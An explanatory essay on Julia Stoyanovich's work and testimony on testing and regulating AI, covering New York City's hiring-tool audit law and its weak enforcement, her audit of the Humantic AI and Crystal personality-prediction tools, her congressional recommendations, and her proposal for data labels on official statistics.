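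In May 2023 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held separate roundtables for employers, auditors and worker advocates, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. It had already adopted the rules by then.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell students to look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students behaved like job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices were from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time.

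The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might notify applicants by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

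Employers also have a reason to conclude they are exempt. Breaking the law would cost at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, whereas a published audit with low ratios could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. This may partly explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The reports were also of little use to applicants. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, often without finding one, and none of the reports had enough explanation to help a person decide whether to apply.

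A larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, found less favorable results. It covered 116 bias audits, all the researchers could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

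The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. To see how much this could matter, suppose that in the example above another 60 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 60 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 36 of 240 women, or 15%, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If all 60 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

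Some audits provided almost no information about the tool in use. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. Others pooled records from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool performed at the company that posted the audit. Even a good audit of a scoring tool may not reflect how an employer uses the scores, because it counts who scored above the median, while an employer might interview only the top tenth.

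### The State Comptroller's audit

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

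The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none, where the worst violations are likely to be.

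The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. This is a weak defense, because an agency that waits for complaints and does not receive most of them would see little evidence either way. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints, train staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask the city's technology office for help. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it might review some.

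DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect more investigations and higher penalties. The department's web page on the law mentions no amendment and no penalties imposed.

### What her proposals would have changed

Stoyanovich's proposals would have mainly improved the content of the audits and notices. A requirement to show that a tool works would have caught the products Parity described, which treat groups equally but don't work. Uniform criteria could have ruled out audits based on random numbers. A posting label on each job advertisement would have spared applicants the search that the Cornell students failed at.

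The labels might also have led to more complaints. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants can hardly know unless the employer discloses them. But an employer that ignores the current notice requirement would probably ignore a labeling requirement too, and better-informed applicants would still have had to use the same hotline.

Wider audits would have been harder to carry out than Stoyanovich's testimony in 2022 and 2023 suggests. Auditors already lack data on the race or sex of many applicants, and they would have even less data on disability. She told the Council in 2020 that disability discrimination is "notoriously difficult to detect" because people often do not report a disability.

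Her recommendations did not address the problem behind null compliance, which is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The NYCLU's objection to the definition came closer to addressing this. She also did not ask for a passing score or active inspections. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. That would make late or missing renewals easy to spot, but an employer that considered its tool exempt would still not register.

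## Her arguments for testing and regulating AI

Stoyanovich bases her proposals for hiring software on a general view of AI systems. In her 2020 testimony to the City Council, she called them "engineering artifacts" that have no common sense or empathy and cannot answer for what they do. In her view, people are responsible for how these systems work because people build them and choose to use them. She called the opposite view "magical thinking". She argued that people who trust a system enough to use it must make sure that it is safe and achieves its stated purpose.

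Stoyanovich argued that hiring software, and audits of it, are "only as good as the standards and objectives to which we hold them". She was responding to a common sales argument that software is the only fair option because human recruiters are biased. Objectives in hiring often conflict, and data cannot determine which should take priority. For example, an employer may want to fill a post quickly, while applicants want a careful reading of their records.

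Stoyanovich said that "all of us collectively" are responsible, which does not tell a rejected applicant whom to hold to account. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) shows how hard that can be to work out. One company may supply the software that reads résumés and another the model that ranks them, while the employer sets the cutoff. Each part may seem fair by itself and still contribute to discrimination when combined with the others. New York City's law puts all the duties on the employer, who usually cannot inspect the vendor's model. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every company cooperated, none could see enough to audit the whole system. Stoyanovich's principle still holds, since people made those choices, but it needs rules that assign the testing to a specific party.

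### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

In 2022 her team published an audit of two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predict a job applicant's personality from a résumé or an online profile. The team used applicant profiles it had collected in a study approved by a research ethics board. It based the audit on assumptions the vendors themselves make. For instance, if a tool measures personality, its result should not depend on the file format of a résumé.

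The method is to change one thing that should not matter, keep everything else the same and compare the results. In 2020 Stoyanovich told the Council about an earlier experiment of this kind. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon created two groups of imaginary web users who differed only in their stated gender. Google showed ads for a coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women. The hiring audit varied features of the input, such as its source (a résumé or a LinkedIn profile) and the résumé's format (PDF or plain text).

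Crystal and Humantic AI were both substantially unstable. Crystal often gave a person different personality scores when only the file format changed, from PDF to plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to other data, often incorrectly. This may be the more serious fault, because a tool that uses the wrong person's data will misjudge an applicant however good its model is. The team concluded that neither tool could be considered a valid testing instrument.

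That conclusion depends on the relation between stability and validity. A test is stable if small or irrelevant changes to the input do not change the output much, and valid to the extent that it measures what it claims to measure. An unstable test cannot be valid, just as a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it cannot be measuring weight accurately. But a stable test can still be invalid. A program that ranked applicants by the length of their surnames would give the same ranking from a PDF and a text file, but it would reveal nothing about personality.

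Random error in a tool's scores limits how well they can predict job performance. Suppose a tool scores the same people twice, from two versions of their résumés. Let *r* be the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. If the differences between the sets are random error, neither set can have a correlation above √*r* with anything else, including job performance. That limit is about 0.71 when *r* is 0.5 and about 0.95 when *r* is 0.9. A common standard in psychological testing is an *r* of at least 0.9, and preferably 0.95, when a score will affect a decision about an individual.

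The formula's ceiling of 0.71 is well above zero, so an unstable test might still predict something about applicants on average. Stoyanovich wanted auditors to determine whether a tool picks people better than a coin flip. The audit did not test that, which would require data on how the people the tool recommended later performed at work. It did show a serious problem for individual applicants, who may lose a job because of a file format and have no way to find out.

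A high correlation can also hide a problem. If a tool took ten points off everyone's score for using a PDF, the two sets of scores would still rank people in the same order. But an employer with a fixed passing score would reject more of the people who sent PDFs. An auditor therefore has to check the size of the scores as well as their order.

The results describe the two products at the time of the audit, and either company may have changed its software since. A faulty file reader, for example, is much easier to fix than a personality model that does not work. The team released its audit code as an open-source library, so others can repeat the tests on later versions or other products.

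### Other tools and a vendor's defense

Sharma and Molamohammadi report that independent audits of hiring tools are still rare and that little independent evidence supports vendors' claims to reduce bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the largest recent study, by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern, covered more than 4 million applications to 156 employers, most of them very large. All the employers used Pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. According to Fortune (2026), more than a quarter of applications from Black candidates were for positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. That figure counts every Black candidate's application for those positions, so it does not show how many the software wrongly rejected. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

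The study compares groups, while Stoyanovich's team compared two results for the same person, so a tool can pass either test and fail the other. But the study adds a reason to care about stability. Kathleen Creel, one of its authors, pointed out that when one vendor dominates a sector, its flaws can spread across the whole sector. An applicant misread by one employer's software can usually try elsewhere, but if the other employers use the same software, the same file may produce the same mistake each time.

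Vendors can answer that a person makes the final decision. Talenteria, which sells recruiting software, took this position in July 2026 in reply to findings from the campaign group Privacy International. Talenteria (2026) agreed that hiring tools should be transparent, explainable and subject to human oversight, and described its own product as supporting recruiters rather than replacing them. This fits Stoyanovich's view that people must answer for decisions, but testing is still needed, because a recruiter who sees one score from one file has no reason to suspect that another file format would have produced a different one.

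### What she asked the Senate for

Stoyanovich made these arguments in November 2023 at one of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI. In *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), she said that "most AI systems are high-impact". She counted beneficial uses as high-impact, and her first example was using AI alongside radiologists to improve diagnosis, which she said would be irresponsible not to try.

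She described several kinds of harm. A single error can kill, as when a self-driving car crashes or an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian in a wheelchair for a motorized fighter. Smaller errors can add up, for example when many employers' systems turn away older people. Systems that steer people toward products or opinions can make their own predictions come true. And some systems do not work; her examples included the résumé tool that reacts to file formats and the chatbot that invents evidence for a wrong answer. She said the same basic questions apply to a simple scoring program and to generative AI: what is the system for, does it work, and how does anyone know?

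If most systems are high-impact, the label does not help a regulator decide where to begin. Stoyanovich was more specific about disclosure, which she wanted Congress to require first for the federal government's own systems. She also argued that people should know when AI plays a part in decisions about hiring, education, housing, credit or health care, and that organizations should explain what a system is meant to do and how they checked that it does it. She called New York City's hiring law "a good first step" but said it lacked this kind of information.

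Disclosure can also be useless, and she gave an example from her own family. New York's education department gives each child a random number that sets their priority for a place in middle school. Under public pressure, it began to show parents the numbers, but as long strings in hexadecimal, which counts in sixteens and uses the letters a to f for 10 to 15. Her son's number began with "a5", which is 10 × 16 + 5, or 165, on a scale from 0 to 255. That puts him at about the 65th percentile. Few parents could have worked out the percentile themselves, but the department could have given it to them.

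She also wanted an independent body to enforce disclosure. She cited New York City, where officials had promised openness about their own systems since 2017 but had disclosed few of them, with nobody outside the government to check. She said Congress should use financial incentives or pressure to get state and local governments to meet federal disclosure standards. The city's record supports her on the need for independent oversight, since much of what the public knows about the city's shortcomings comes from the State Comptroller's audits.

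Her most ambitious proposal was a tax on high-impact AI, similar to a carbon tax, to pay for research, education and regulation. She compared relying on companies for responsible AI research to relying on oil companies for climate change research. When four leading developers announced a safety fund of just over $10 million, she called the amount negligible compared with their value. She also asked for an inquiry into AI's environmental effects, after which Congress could use taxes to discourage wasteful uses. The statement gives no rate for either tax. If her own description is right, a tax on high-impact AI would apply to most systems. She would let industry take part in research "only as appropriate", which does not make clear how she would judge support such as Meta's funding of her own work.

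### The DeepSeek hearing

On April 8, 2025, Stoyanovich testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and competition with China. That January, DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones at a reportedly lower cost. Stoyanovich argued that openness and testing would help the United States compete.

*DeepSeek and the Future of AI* (2025), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center where Stoyanovich is a partner investigator, sets out her three recommendations. The first is public funding for open research, including datasets, model development and access to computing power. The second is disclosure of how developers design, train and evaluate their models. The government would require such disclosure in AI work it funds and encourage it in commercial models, with public benchmarks and audits that check whether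 others can reproduce a result. The third is strong data protection, with limits on how AI models collect and use data and less exposure of Americans' data to countries without safeguards. She cites Europe's data protection law as a useful reference but says the American approach should reflect American values and interests.

Under her second recommendation, a private company that took no federal money could decline the incentives and disclose nothing. The recommendation would not bind DeepSeek either. Still, the hearing showed why disclosure matters. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, when a member asked whether DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate, another witness, Adam Thierer, replied that nobody could verify them from public data.

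Thierer, a senior fellow at that free-market institute, drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) argued that the United States would beat China through the freedom to innovate, and that "fear-based policies" would help China win. He wanted Congress to create a national framework that would override, or at least pause, almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. His model was 1990s internet policy, which included a moratorium on certain taxes on internet services.

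Thierer's complaint about a patchwork has some merit. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that Colorado's AI law gives duties to both developers and the organizations that use their systems, while New York City's applies only to employers. A company that works in many places could face many such differences. But Thierer's figure counts proposals, most of which may never become law. His tax comparison is also imperfect. A pause on taxes costs a government revenue, whereas a pause on rules for hiring tools could leave applicants with only general discrimination laws, which don't require anyone to test the software. He supported some state action, and praised Utah for studying the issue and letting companies experiment under supervision.

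Thierer and Stoyanovich disagreed most sharply over the role of government. Thierer said investment and a permissive legal framework were both necessary, but the framework drives the investment. Stoyanovich called for "bold federal action, sustained investment", as TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek* reports, and warned against leaving strategic innovation and governance to private companies.

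Stoyanovich and Thierer also agreed on some points. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, reports that both recommended open models, transparency and rules that do not hinder innovation. Their own recommendations show that both favored openness, although Thierer stressed open-source models and Stoyanovich stressed open research. It is less certain that they agreed on transparency, because the newsletter combined their answers to one question, and R Street's account of Thierer's answer does not mention transparency. Both also wanted the country to attract foreign talent. Thierer said he would like Chinese students to stay, and Stoyanovich described severe damage from restrictive immigration policies and cuts to research funding.

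She made her most specific request on behalf of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators shared access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024 and had made more than 150 awards by the time of the hearing, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Stoyanovich said the country could not compete with China without such a resource. Her own group had used it to assess large language models, including DeepSeek's, and "to do things we could not have done" otherwise. She is therefore an interested party, but the request also relates to her case for testing, because outsiders need large computers to check large models and most universities cannot afford enough of them.

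The resource has had support from both parties. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, had recently led the reintroduction of the CREATE AI Act, which would make the resource permanent and had failed in the previous Congress. He also shared Thierer's concern about state bills and wanted fewer state rules. At a later hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Obernolte welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for supporting the resource's continuation, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The plan does not give the resource the permanent legal basis that the bill would.

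### Human effort and accountability

In February 2026 Stoyanovich spoke twice at the United Nations in New York. According to NYU Tandon, she gave the first talk, "The Joys of Doing, Learning, and Being", on a panel about AI and young people, and opened it with her children's story, *Happy Birthd-AI*. Drawing on Aristotle, Epicurus and the American philosopher John Dewey, she argued that joy comes from effort, and that people who let an algorithm provide every answer lose the pleasure of discovery.

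She also said people need a "space where thinking and doing meet", because they become less accountable when AI does too much of the work. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight. For example, a doctor who no longer reads scans will find it harder to notice when the software has misread one. In her Senate statement, she had already said that radiologists would need training to use AI while keeping control.

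The two claims don't always apply to the same tasks. Few people enjoy checking invoices, yet someone may need to keep doing it to catch fraud. Cooking dinner may be worth keeping because people enjoy it, even though nobody has to account for the result. Stoyanovich's answer was collaboration, in which machines extend what people can do. That aim is sensible, but it leaves schools and employers to decide which work people should keep.

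### Labels for official statistics

In her second talk, to senior officials from national statistical agencies, she applied her "nutritional label" to the figures they publish. She argued that releasing data openly is no longer enough, because AI systems now collect, summarize and recombine it without the context that gives it meaning. Her example was a question about a country's gross domestic product.

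Some invented figures show how the answer can go wrong. Suppose a statistical office reports that GDP grew by 0.5% in the first quarter, revises that to 0.1%, and then reports growth of 0.3% for the second quarter. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. Someone asks an AI system whether growth is speeding up. If the system uses the original first-quarter figure, growth seems to have slowed from 0.5% to 0.3%. With the revised figure, it seems to have risen from 0.1% to 0.3%. But that rise of 0.2 points is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so the correct answer is that the data don't show whether growth is speeding up.

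Stoyanovich proposed labeling data with its source, date, uncertainty and conditions of use, in a form that software can read. In the example, the date would let a system discard the outdated figure, and the margin of error would indicate that it should not report a trend. The source would let the user check the answer with the office that produced the numbers. She also called for ways to report errors to the people responsible for the data, since a statistical office may otherwise never learn that an AI system is misquoting it.

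These labels have an advantage over the ones she proposed for hiring tools. Employers and vendors may have reasons to hide how they judge applicants, whereas statistical offices want people to understand their figures and already publish most of this information. But the labels depend on AI developers, because a label survives only if the system that collects the data keeps and uses it. Stoyanovich acknowledged that the data passes through "systems we do not control".

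She expects the problem to grow as AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, become more common. A person may notice that a wrong growth figure looks odd, but an agent may adjust a budget or place an order based on it before anyone sees it. She therefore wants chief statisticians to take responsibility for what happens to their figures after release, which would require cooperation from companies that statistical offices don't supervise.
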